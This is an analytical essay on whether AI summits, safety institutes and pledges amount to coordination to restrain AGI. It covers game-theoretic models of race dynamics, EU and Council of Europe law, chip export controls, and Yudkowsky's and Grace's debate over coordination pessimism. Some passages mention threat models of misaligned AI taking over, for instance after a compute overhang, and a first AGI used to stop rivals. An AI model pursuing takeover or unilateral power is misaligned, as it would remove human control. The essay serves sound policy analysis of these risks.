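# Do AI Summits and Safety Institutes Count as Coordination to Restrain AGI?

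## What would count as coordination to restrain AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Several large companies say they plan to build one or both. Many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, fear that people will lose control of such systems. A good number of these researchers have long been coordination pessimists, meaning they expect that states and companies will not agree in time on limits that stop or slow dangerous AGI.

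Pessimists about coordination and their critics both cite the record since 2023 as support. Governments have held summits, founded institutes that test advanced models, and collected voluntary pledges from the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. No agreement between governments legally limits how capable a model anyone may build, and pessimists take this as confirmation. Their critics reply that institutions grow by stages and that the early stages went well. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo with thirty authors, calls the first two summits successful and credits them with the first international declaration on advanced AI safety, company pledges from several continents, and the founding of national safety institutes. Hardly anyone disputes that these things happened, but people disagree about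 what they are evidence of because they count different things as coordination.

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At about the same time, Britain and the United States set up safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. In May 2024 leading companies signed safety commitments at a second summit in Seoul, and later that year the institutes of several countries formed a network. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. In 2026 some companies paused parts of their work, and governments reached new agreements.

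Soft cooperation covers meetings, declarations, institutes and voluntary pledges that create no legal duty. A binding limit is a rule with legal force that forbids training, building or releasing AI beyond a stated line. Restraint means not building or releasing something that one could, and otherwise would, build or release. The three do not always occur together. A company that decides by itself to shelve a model shows restraint without cooperation. A treaty that capped models far above the size anyone could afford to build would be a binding limit, but it would not lead to any restraint. A laboratory that keeps a voluntary pledge by holding back a model it would otherwise release shows restraint without a legal duty. Defenders of the summits have this last possibility in mind.

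### Legal form and depth

International relations scholars developed scales for comparing agreements long before AI came up. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) grades an arrangement on obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is how far a commitment legally binds those who make it. Precision is how unambiguously the rules define the conduct they require or forbid. Delegation is how much authority the parties give third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret and apply the rules and settle disputes. Each can vary independently of the others. Hard law scores high on all three, or at least on obligation and delegation, and most international arrangements are softer.

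Their examples show the range. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, had fairly precise terms but explicitly no legal force. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer was binding, but its language was mostly general and urged action rather than requiring it. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added detailed, binding rules on ozone-depleting substances, though it gave almost no authority to third parties. The Group of Seven is low on precision, legal obligation and authority given to third parties. Soft cooperation on AI belongs at the low-obligation end, near the Group of Seven when its language is vague and near Helsinki when a pledge specifies steps.

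Soft agreements have advantages. Governments can reach them faster, give up less sovereignty, and change course when nobody yet knows which rule will look sensible in two years, as in AI policy. Abbott and colleagues also observe that nonbinding declarations can, over time, shape what states expect of one another and so prepare the way for harder agreements. Duncan Snidal, one of Abbott's co-authors, later co-wrote the memo that praises the AI summits. The two positions are consistent, since anyone who treats law as a matter of degree has little reason to dismiss a declaration just because it is nonbinding.

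This scale deliberately leaves out how much a rule requires. Abbott and colleagues point out that a nonbinding declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty. The more important problem for AI is that a treaty can be fully hard law yet require its members to do only what they were already doing.

Deciding what counts as coordination requires a measure of depth. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They accept the finding of some lawyers and political scientists that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, but reject the conclusion that enforcement therefore matters little. They compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who hears few wrong notes at the district's orchestra concerts after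 rehearsals are cut and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, not realizing that the orchestras have switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, so a good compliance record may show only that the treaties required little.

They back this up with a model of two countries that agree to cut tariffs. Without a treaty, each would charge 100 percent. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefit, so deeper cuts need longer retaliation to hold. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, a 5 percent cut holds if cheating brings two periods of punishment. Even the threat of permanent punishment supports a cut of only about 37 percent.

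The history of arms control fits this account fairly well. The first SALT agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number the two sides already had or were building. SALT II would have let total nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent, in line with what both had planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more of its members, who also cheated much more. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations and did little about those it knew of. By contrast, as trade rules and European integration deepened, their members also strengthened enforcement.

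Downs and colleagues acknowledge some counterexamples. The treaties on intermediate-range missiles and strategic arms at the end of the Cold War made large cuts with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so nobody knows what it would have built without the treaties. That is reasonable, but it also shows how much their argument depends on a counterfactual that no one can observe. They admit this, calling their estimates of depth crude, and suggest two possible baselines, the situation on the day of signing or the trend before it.

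The depth of an AI agreement, meaning how much it changes what governments and companies do, depends on whether it is compared with conditions at signing or with what would have happened without it. Capabilities have risen quickly, and companies plan further rises, so a rule that held models at today's level would look shallow by the first comparison but very deep by the second. A pledge to publish a safety policy that the company was already drafting has almost no depth by either. Judging a kept promise therefore requires knowing what the government or company had planned to do anyway.

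### Agreeing on a standard and agreeing not to race

Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement only when someone gains by cheating, and in some agreements nobody does. Suppose two countries must each choose a format for reporting AI accidents. Either format works, but the reports are useless unless both countries use the same one. In the table, each cell lists country A's payoff first and country B's second.

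| | B uses format X | B uses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format X** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format Y** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Once both countries have settled on X, a country that switches alone reduces its payoff from 3 to 0, so the agreement is self-enforcing. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country gains by changing its choice alone. The countries need to meet only to choose between them.

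Now let the choice be between holding back from a dangerous line of AI development and racing along it.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A summit can produce a communiqué in either game, and the communiqués may read alike, but only the one about formats will hold by itself. This contrast is conventional. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, for example, uses the prisoner's dilemma for capability races and coordination games for standard-setting. Much of what safety institutes do together, such as comparing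 test methods, resembles the game in the first table. Success there is welcome, but it is weak evidence about success in the second.

Repetition makes restraint more likely in the second game. Suppose the game repeats indefinitely, each side values a payoff one round later at a fraction d of its present worth, and any cheating leads both sides to race permanently. Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − d). Cheating is worth 4 once and 1 in every later round, or 4 + d/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good if d is at least one third, which is not a demanding condition. If cheating can go undetected for n rounds, earning 4 in each, the condition becomes that d raised to the power n must be at least one third. For d = 0.9, an agreement holds if cheating can stay hidden for ten rounds, but not for eleven. If a lone racer can win something final, such as a superintelligence that settles who is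 in charge, there is no later round in which to punish it, and the incentives are the same as in a single round.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a related result in a much richer model. Two firms each choose a speed of development between zero and full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. In the simplest version, the disaster rate is a constant h. Let r be the rate at which firms discount the future, k the growth rate of each firm's profits when both go at full speed, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If two equally advanced firms keep pace with safety, their value is proportional to 1/(r − gk). If they race from the same point, it is proportional to 1/(r − k + h). Keeping pace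 with safety is therefore at least as good as racing when h ≥ (1 − g)k. If racing makes profits grow 10 percent a year and safety research moves at half speed, the threshold is a disaster rate of 5 percent a year.

That compares only the two joint outcomes, and either firm might still break away. Fudenberg and Koh study equilibria in which firms respond to the current state of the race. They find that, of the two patterns, only racing survives when the risk is low, both are possible when it is intermediate, and only pacing survives when it is high. Secrecy also makes pacing harder to sustain, because the longer a firm can hide its internal progress before releasing a product, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. The firms in the model care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that counting the harm to everyone else would make pacing easier.

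*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only for fear that the other will. The second table becomes a trust dilemma if any race, by one side or both, carries a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves each side with a payoff of −4. The lone racer's expected payoff then drops from 4 to 2.8, which is less than the 3 it gets by holding back. If the other side races, joining in gives 0.25 and holding back gives −0.6. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable.

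The 15 percent comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which models two superpowers that must each race or pause. The result depends on the gap in their capabilities, the advantage of winning, uncertainty about whether superintelligence is feasible, and above all the harm from losing control of it. If that harm is great enough, both pause even if they don't trust each other. If it is small, both race, and the incentive to race is strongest when their capabilities are nearly equal. Between these extremes, they may face the trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The arithmetic does not depend on their affiliation, but the choice of 15 percent deserves more suspicion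 because it is drawn from surveys in which researchers disagree widely.

Roussel and colleagues add that states act on the danger they perceive, whatever the true danger is. I think the crux is what leaders believe. If the leaders of the few countries and companies that matter believe there is a large chance of catastrophe, an agreement could change their behaviour greatly and need little punishment to hold, because nobody would want to break it. The link Downs and colleagues draw between depth and enforcement would then be weak, and they say themselves that their argument fails if prisoner's dilemmas are rarer than game theorists assume. If the leaders do not believe it, the second table stands as first written, and leaders will break soft promises when they become burdensome. In either case, each side needs to see what the other is doing.

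### Three hard cases

Governments have passed some AI rules that have legal force, but that doesn't mean those rules set binding limits on AGI.

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest candidate. Since August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The most advanced models face closer oversight, which covers risks including loss of human control (Business Today, *EU's AI Act goes live*). Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for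 information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. It also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure the rules are fully enforced, up to removing models from the market.

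The EU AI Act is much harder law than any summit text, judged by obligation, precision and delegation. But it sets no level of capability above which a company may not train or release a model. A large training run brings more scrutiny, and a company that meets its duties may go on to build something more powerful. The Commission could conceivably keep a particular model out of Europe. That would be a real restriction on release, but it would rest on a judgement about that model rather than a limit fixed in advance. It would also be a European decision, and the company could go on building elsewhere.

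The Act does contain outright bans. The newest, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A provider violates the ban by building a system for that purpose, or by leaving out adequate safeguards where such output is foreseeable. As the law firm William Fry puts it in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), "Capability alone does not engage the prohibition." The EU enacted this binding limit while many governments were saying that AI law should wait. It shows that legislators can forbid a kind of AI system when the harm is concrete and few voters want the product, but neither condition would hold for a cap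 on general capability.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, looks harder still, because it is a treaty. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign, and Canada and Japan followed. It aims to ensure that the development and use of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it sets no cap on capability. As of September 2026 it had not entered into force. That takes five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe, and only the European Union had deposited one, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business outlet whose title means "easy to sign, harder to keep". The article follows an analysis by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls this "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that for now works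 as a signal. Governments already get credit for signing, and signing has some legal effect, since signatories must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose before they ratify.

American export controls on AI chips are the opposite case. They set technical limits, carry penalties and cost American companies sales. Washington introduced the broad controls on China in October 2022 and has changed them several times since. They limit what Chinese laboratories can train by limiting the hardware they can buy. But China never agreed to the controls, so its laboratories are being denied hardware rather than choosing restraint. The controls also leave American developers free to build whatever they like at home. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, such controls would widen the gap between leader and laggard, which can ease the pressure of a close race or produce the lopsided case in which the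 laggard races anyway.

Export controls could still become part of an agreement. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that countries should be able to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified how they regulate frontier AI. Countries would then accept inspection in exchange for chips. He argues that the chip supply chain suits this because many of its steps have only one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has six to 59 manufacturers. But as long as one government alone decides who gets chips, the controls are evidence that it can impose limits on a rival. They are little evidence of whether the two governments could agree on limits.

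### The five questions

The same test can therefore be put to every case, from the Bletchley declaration to the agreements of 2026:

1. Did the parties that matter join?
2. Is there a stated limit?
3. Is there verification or a penalty?
4. Did anyone do or forgo something because of it?
5. Did it make a later limit easier?

Coordination to restrain AGI would have to include the parties able to build frontier AI or to deny others the means. Belfield estimates that five to ten companies can build it. Their home governments matter as much, above all the United States and China. A declaration with sixty signatories, none of them American or Chinese, would leave the race unchanged. Coordination would also have to set a specific limit. "We will manage severe risks" is only an intention until the parties define which risks are severe and how they will respond.

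On the third, requiring a world police force would be too strict. Downs and colleagues themselves suspect that the most effective enforcement is decentralised, as when one state responds to another's cheating by withdrawing its own concessions. Finding a violation does little if nobody responds, as happened when American officials knew of Japan's breaches of the naval treaty. Pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its release, counts as verification only if the testers see the model that the company will release and somebody can act on what they find.

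The fourth question is the most important and the hardest, because answering it again requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Velasco and colleagues say that the summits strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies. That may well be true, and it would count, but showing it would require evidence that a company delayed a model or added a test when it otherwise would not have. A company that pauses out of self-interest, because it fears its own system, has shown restraint, but an agreement should get credit only for any restraint it added.

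Defenders of soft cooperation have their best case on the fifth question, and they would choose the ozone treaties as their precedent. The parties went from a vague convention in 1985 to precise limits in 1987. Abbott and colleagues give that example, but also two that went differently. The legal form of the whaling regime stayed much the same, and exchange-rate rules got softer when governments let their currencies float. They take no position on whether law tends to harden. Downs and colleagues doubt even the ozone case, citing research that the Montreal Protocol codified cuts that polluters were already willing to make, and noting that most of the cuts came before ratification. Soft steps can also get in the way of stronger ones if signing brings a government enough credit at home that it feels no need to do more.

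Even if the answer to the fifth question is favourable, limits have to come soon enough to matter. Belfield thinks the first steps towards an international regime have already been taken, but he expects the institutions he describes to take years or decades to build, and notes that the nuclear regime took decades. Coordination pessimism is a claim about whether limits will come in time, so if the summits led to a binding limit in 2045, that would prove their defenders right only if nobody could build dangerous AGI before then.

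## What the pessimists predicted

The best-known pessimistic forecasts about coordination are those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on the danger from AI smarter than people. He made most of them in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT and before any AI summit. He mainly asked whether anything could stop the last careless builder of AGI. He seldom wrote about governments specifically, so readers have to infer much of what he expected of them.

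### Yudkowsky's forecasts, 2021 and 2022

In an online chat in early September 2021, a guest asked Yudkowsky whether his grim outlook came mainly from technical or social difficulties. "Technical difficulties," he answered, according to the transcript MIRI published that November. He said that even in a much better social situation, a handful of coordinated projects could not prevent somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later", and neither could a handful of major governments unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

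The guest replied that this sounded like a very large coordination problem, since humanity was failing to agree not to build the thing. Yudkowsky said he hadn't been considering a humanity with a telepathic hivemind. He had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in computing and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, but Earth "was never going to go down that route". He said that, given any level of coordination he found remotely plausible, the problem was technical.

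He called the difficulty technical because he took it as settled that no coordinated worldwide halt would happen. The remaining task was to align an AI powerful enough to stop the next group, and to do so before that group arrived. Someone who gave a worldwide halt a one-in-five chance could accept everything he said about alignment and still call the problem social.

He also predicted that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would probably get to AGI first. If no foreign state stole the code, someone else would get there a year later, and if that was Anthropic, he could imagine it holding back too. Within two years the technology would reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing copies from one another. He could see how one might try to slow this down. National security officials might persuade their foreign counterparts that running stolen AGI code is as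 bad as a full nuclear launch, and the leading groups might agree not to rush. He wasn't sure these steps were possible in practice, and in plausible best cases he expected them to gain a couple of years.

Another guest asked about stirring up public fear. Yudkowsky asked what good a delay of three months or two years would do if everyone died at the end. He thought opportunistic officials would more likely use the fear to argue that their own country must have AGI first. A guest objected that public hostility had surely slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that the hostility had driven the science into other countries and left no room for good uses, so it was a poor example of directing public fear to a good end.

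Yudkowsky qualified some of this in a preface to the transcript. The AI researcher Andrew Critch had reminded him that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because people who think coordination is impossible will not try it. Yudkowsky added that at least some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to prefer coordinating to destroying the world. He was pessimistic about what would happen once the technology had spread beyond them. He therefore expected that cooperation among the leading companies would not be enough, but did not predict that they would refuse to cooperate.

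On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post on MIRI's "new" strategy, "Death with Dignity". *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) quotes its passage on coordination. Yudkowsky wrote that the problem "isn't primarily a social-political problem" of getting people to listen, because if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world "a year(?) later" (the question mark is his). The April Fools' Day date caused some confusion, and *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, an essay that reprints part of the post, admits to not knowing how seriously to take it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, later endorsed a clarification that the title was a joke, but that a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by their say in decisions, did think humanity's chances were very low.

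Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the argument more fully in June 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. The fourth is that people cannot just decide not to build it, because AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He predicted that two years after the leading actor became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He argued that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay this, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

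Since he did not expect that, he concluded that the first group to build AGI must use it to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example was an AI that burns all the world's AI chips, which he said he did not advocate and offered only to show roughly how much power the task would take. He expected every sufficiently powerful act to remain politically unacceptable. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* quotes him making the same point in a late 2021 conversation and adding that, as far as he could tell, no act people could carry out without superintelligence would be enough, a claim that, taken literally, covers treaties too.

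### Four claims about governments

"Governments will never coordinate on AGI" can mean at least four things, ranging from very pessimistic to somewhat less so. Evidence against one claim may not count against the next, less pessimistic one.

| Claim | What would refute it | Precise enough to score? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will ignore the risk | Leaders of major states treat loss of control over AI as a danger and put officials to work on it | Yes |
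| They will notice but do nothing useful | A government measure delays, changes or stops a dangerous system | No, because nobody defined "useful" |
| They will cooperate but not bind themselves | The United States and China both accept a binding limit | Yes, once someone adds a deadline |
| They may bind themselves, but too late or too weakly | A limit takes effect before anyone can build dangerous AGI, and then holds | Only in part, because nobody can observe when the clock starts |

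It is hard to find a prominent pessimist who flatly predicted that governments would ignore the risk. The closest is an objection Grace had often heard, based on experience arguing with academics, that it was practically impossible to convince even AI professors, let alone a real fraction of humanity. MIRI has since moved well away from any such view. Its 2024 strategy update reported much more discussion of extinction risk, including among policymakers, and said the discussion had improved. The later edition of *AGI Ruin* opens with a statement, endorsed by hundreds of scientists, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

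More people thought governments would notice but do nothing useful. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher whom Grace quotes, thought any attempt to slow AGI research through regulation would fail because politicians, voters and businesses like research, which creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought the attempt would make AI researchers see the safety community as enemies. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, asked why governments would jointly prevent dangerous AI when they had not banned gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more transmissible or more harmful. Yudkowsky similarly expected fear to feed a race.

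The biological comparison seems to me the best evidence the pessimists had. The danger was easy to explain, a pandemic had just shown everyone the harm, and the research had no commercial lobby on the scale of the AI industry's. Byrnes's argument is weaker, because it would also wrongly predict that governments don't obstruct medical research or nuclear power.

This claim is hard to score because the pessimists disagree about what counts as "useful". Yudkowsky considers a measure useless if someone else can still build AGI a year later, while Grace considers a year's delay useful. A law that delayed AGI by a year would therefore confirm the claim by Yudkowsky's standard and refute it by Grace's. Only the part about racing is specific enough to check, by looking at whether officials justify national AGI projects by the need to build AGI before somebody worse does.

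The prediction closest to the record outlined in the first section is that governments would cooperate without binding themselves. Yudkowsky does not make it in the 2021 chat, where he treats cooperation mainly as something a few companies might manage. Scott Alexander, who writes *Astral Codex Ten*, came nearer. In Grace's summary, he worried that coordinating with the whole world seemed wildly tricky, since some countries are "large, scary, and hard to talk to", and that a slowdown would fall mostly on the United States. Those are reasons to expect no binding agreement, but not to expect summits, institutes and pledges. Downs and colleagues' point about undemanding treaties supports the prediction much better. Pessimists can borrow that argument, but doing so would not show that they predicted the outcome.

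The pessimists also gave no date. Their prediction of "no binding limit" has been true so far, and it will stay true until governments adopt one. An example of a forecast that could be scored is that the United States and China will not both accept a legal cap on training before 2030.

Yudkowsky argued that limits would come too late or be too weak. He pointed to the spread of chips and algorithms, and to the incentives of researchers, who earn status and salary by publishing work that shortens the time left before AGI. He also doubted that companies could keep secrets, because if 150 people at a firm know an idea, some will talk about it with outsiders over a beer. These are reasonable observations about 2021, but the estimates he drew from them for the gap between the first builder of AGI and the next range from three months to three years in different places, and he gave no probabilities.

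A bigger problem is that the claim counts time from when the leader gains "the capability to destroy the world". Nobody outside a laboratory can see when that happens, and perhaps nobody inside can either. The timing was also very uncertain. Soares put the odds of AGI by 2070 at around 85 percent, and said he would not be very shocked to learn that some group was already on the brink. A treaty in 2035 could be early or much too late. The claim depends most on the last of the first section's five questions, whether soft steps bring a later limit closer, and no single summit could refute it.

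### Grace's case for slowing down

Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop. She published her essay on 22 December 2022 for people who already feared AGI. She complained that they had spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, yet when that proved hard, they dismissed the idea of stopping dangerous AI because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. Her first guess was that slowing down was "probably" right, though she didn't claim to know, and she wanted people to think about it before dismissing it.

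For Grace, slowing down could mean putting less money into AI generally, moving researchers from riskier work to safer work, or halting some kinds of work until there was good reason to think it safe. She argued that such restraint is ordinary. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists organised a moratorium on some early recombinant DNA experiments. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic enhancement, even though these might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to abstain. China imprisoned the scientist who edited the genes of babies. Grace's reading of the history of human genetics was the opposite of Yudkowsky's, who saw it as a science driven abroad.

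She also argued that coordination doesn't require a grand treaty that everyone is tempted to break. People everywhere avoid eating sand without a treaty, because eating it is bad for them. If AGI is likely to kill its builders along with everyone else, spreading good information about that danger might achieve most of what a treaty would.

To make this exact she changed the payoffs of an arms race step by step. In her basic race, building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Now suppose that any building, by one side or both, also brings a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which everyone loses ten. The expected payoffs, Alice's first, are these:

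| | Bob builds | Bob passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice builds** | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| **Alice passes** | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player now does best by copying the other, as in the trust dilemma of the first section. More generally, let p be the chance of disaster in Grace's set-up. If the rival passes, building yields 9 − 20p against 0 for passing, so passing is better once p exceeds 45 percent. If the rival builds, building yields −1 − 10p against −10 for passing, so building is better until p reaches 90 percent. Below 45 percent, each player should therefore build whatever the other does, and above 90 percent neither should. Grace says she made these payoffs up. Roussel and colleagues used different payoffs and found that a trust dilemma was possible at much lower risk.

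She added a richer model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one run, unaligned AGI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, plus another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival puts everything into speed. Putting everything into safety is still the best choice, even though it cuts one's own chance of being first from 50 percent to zero, because half of one's safety work also protects the rival's system, and a rival's safe victory is better than one's own unsafe one. This result depends heavily on the assumption that rivals use each other's safety research, but it undercuts the belief that one should always race when an opponent does.

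She replied to Yudkowsky that a couple of years are worth having. One extra year gives eight billion person-years in which somebody might do something useful. International relations shift, and opinion can change fast, as it did in February 2020 when the coronavirus spread. She suspected her colleagues of treating every force as either zero or infinite, so that they counted any temporary delay as no delay. She guessed, on little evidence by her own account, that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would bring a decent slowdown. She also doubted that regulators' ignorance would be much of an obstacle, since badly designed rules slow things down every day.

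Some of those who replied disputed how much the extra time would be worth. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, argued that a slowdown could create an overhang, in which chips keep improving while developers hold back. Capability could then jump suddenly when development resumed, making it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. Grace had anticipated a version of this argument and was unsure whether it held. If her uncertainty is justified, delay is worth less than she hoped, but more than the zero value implied by Yudkowsky's argument.

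### Was the subject taboo?

Grace also wrote that slowing down AI had been under a "quasi-taboo" among people worried about extinction, a phrase she credited to a pseudonymous writer called lc. This set off the sharpest exchange in the replies. Critch, who had left MIRI for academia around 2017, agreed with her. He said he had argued for years that ordinary people can grasp the danger, and that working with outsiders on it had been "fraught to even suggest". He had heard people call those who worked on AI governance delusional. As an example, he cited one of his own posts, which proposed showing surprising capabilities to influential outsiders so that they could help with regulation. Wentworth's question about gain-of-function research was a strongly upvoted reply to that post.

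Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, disagreed. He said people had suggested coordination all the time, and that Yudkowsky himself had long wanted to protect DeepMind's lead, which meant coordinating with outsiders. The dispute, he said, was over what outsiders would do once they saw the danger, and many had responded by working to make AI more capable. The pandemic and the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a prominent donor to AI safety, had lowered Habryka's hopes for the wider world. Another commenter said that frightened people can easily make things worse. OpenAI's founders had worried about AI too, and at first they hoped to make AGI open to everyone.

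The 2021 transcript partly supports both accounts. A guest raised the idea of a public campaign to make AGI research hard, and Yudkowsky answered at length, which is not how people treat a forbidden subject. But he mostly argued that such a campaign would backfire, and the guest, like nearly everyone there, was anonymous. Cooperation between friendly laboratories was a normal topic, but the idea of asking governments to stop everyone seems to have met quick dismissal more often than silence. The evidence on both sides is mostly personal recollection, so "taboo" is probably too strong, though Grace's narrower complaint that people had rejected the idea without much analysis is well supported.

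### From expecting no treaty to asking for one

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for pausing giant AI experiments for at least six months. Less than a week later Yudkowsky wrote in TIME magazine that six months was far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would set a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and lower it as algorithms improved. They would track AI chip sales and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

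These demands closely match his earlier argument. In 2021 he had said that a few governments could not stop AGI unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it, and now he asked them to be willing to risk one. In *AGI Ruin* he had said that joint restraint only delays the end unless hardware and software progress both stop, and now he proposed a ceiling on computing power that would fall to offset better software. His view of what would be enough had changed much less than his view of whether it was worth proposing.

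In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) described a shift from technical alignment research to public communication and policy. One reason was that public opinion had moved. MIRI credited ChatGPT with widening the range of views people could voice in politics, which it called "a glimmer of hope", and thought governments were more likely than before to pass rules to prevent dangerous AI. The other reason was despair about alignment research. If it will not succeed in time, a treaty with poor odds can be the best option left.

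Yudkowsky has also answered his own question about what delay is for. His message to humanity is "back off and augment", meaning that people should halt AI and use the time to make humans more intelligent, so that much smarter people can work on the alignment problem. Someone who finds this far-fetched has less reason to want a permanent halt, but Grace's reasons for delaying AI by a few years would still apply.

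The demand then became more detailed. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for an international halt and for monitoring the chips that could be used to violate it. In November, researchers at MIRI released a draft international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used in training and forbid research that leads towards superintelligence. Because the parties would not trust one another, much of the text concerns verification, mainly by tracking chips and checking their use. The agreement would be deep by any baseline and go far beyond anything governments had signed. The researchers acknowledged that the political will for it did not yet exist.

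It is logically consistent to ask for a treaty while expecting none, just as a patient can try a treatment that works one time in fifty if the others work less often. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* quotes a measure for such efforts from Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity", which counts dignity in humanity's log odds of survival, so that every doubling of the odds earns one bit. Going from a 0.1 to a 0.2 percent chance therefore earns about as much as going from 33 to 50 percent. This gives people a reason to keep working when success is very unlikely, but it is a bad guide for choosing between projects, because the first improvement saves the world one time in a thousand and the second one time in six. The case for campaigning is better put in percentage points. If a campaign adds one point to the chance of survival and more alignment research adds a tenth of a point, campaigning is the better choice,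 even at odds of 50 to 1 against a treaty.

Predicting that there will be no agreement may get in the way of campaigning for one, because it makes an agreement look less attainable. Critch made this point about gloom in 2021. MIRI has chosen to be blunt. In its communications strategy of May 2024, MIRI (2024) accepted that others might discount or disinvite it in the short term, but judged that a reputation for straight talk was worth more. In *Why AI Will Kill Us*, an interview from the spring of 2023, Patel had raised another concern, that calling for a moratorium before AI systems were dangerous might look like crying wolf. Yudkowsky replied that neither he nor the signatories of the open letter were saying that current systems were dangerous.

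The campaign weakens one part of the original forecast. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote as though a worldwide halt was out of the question, and he expected public fear to backfire. By 2023 he was appealing to the public for that halt, and his institute had concluded that government action was more likely than it had thought. He was entitled to change his mind when the evidence changed, but he hadn't put a probability on a halt in 2021, so nobody can tell how much his view changed.

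## The Bletchley Park summit, 2023

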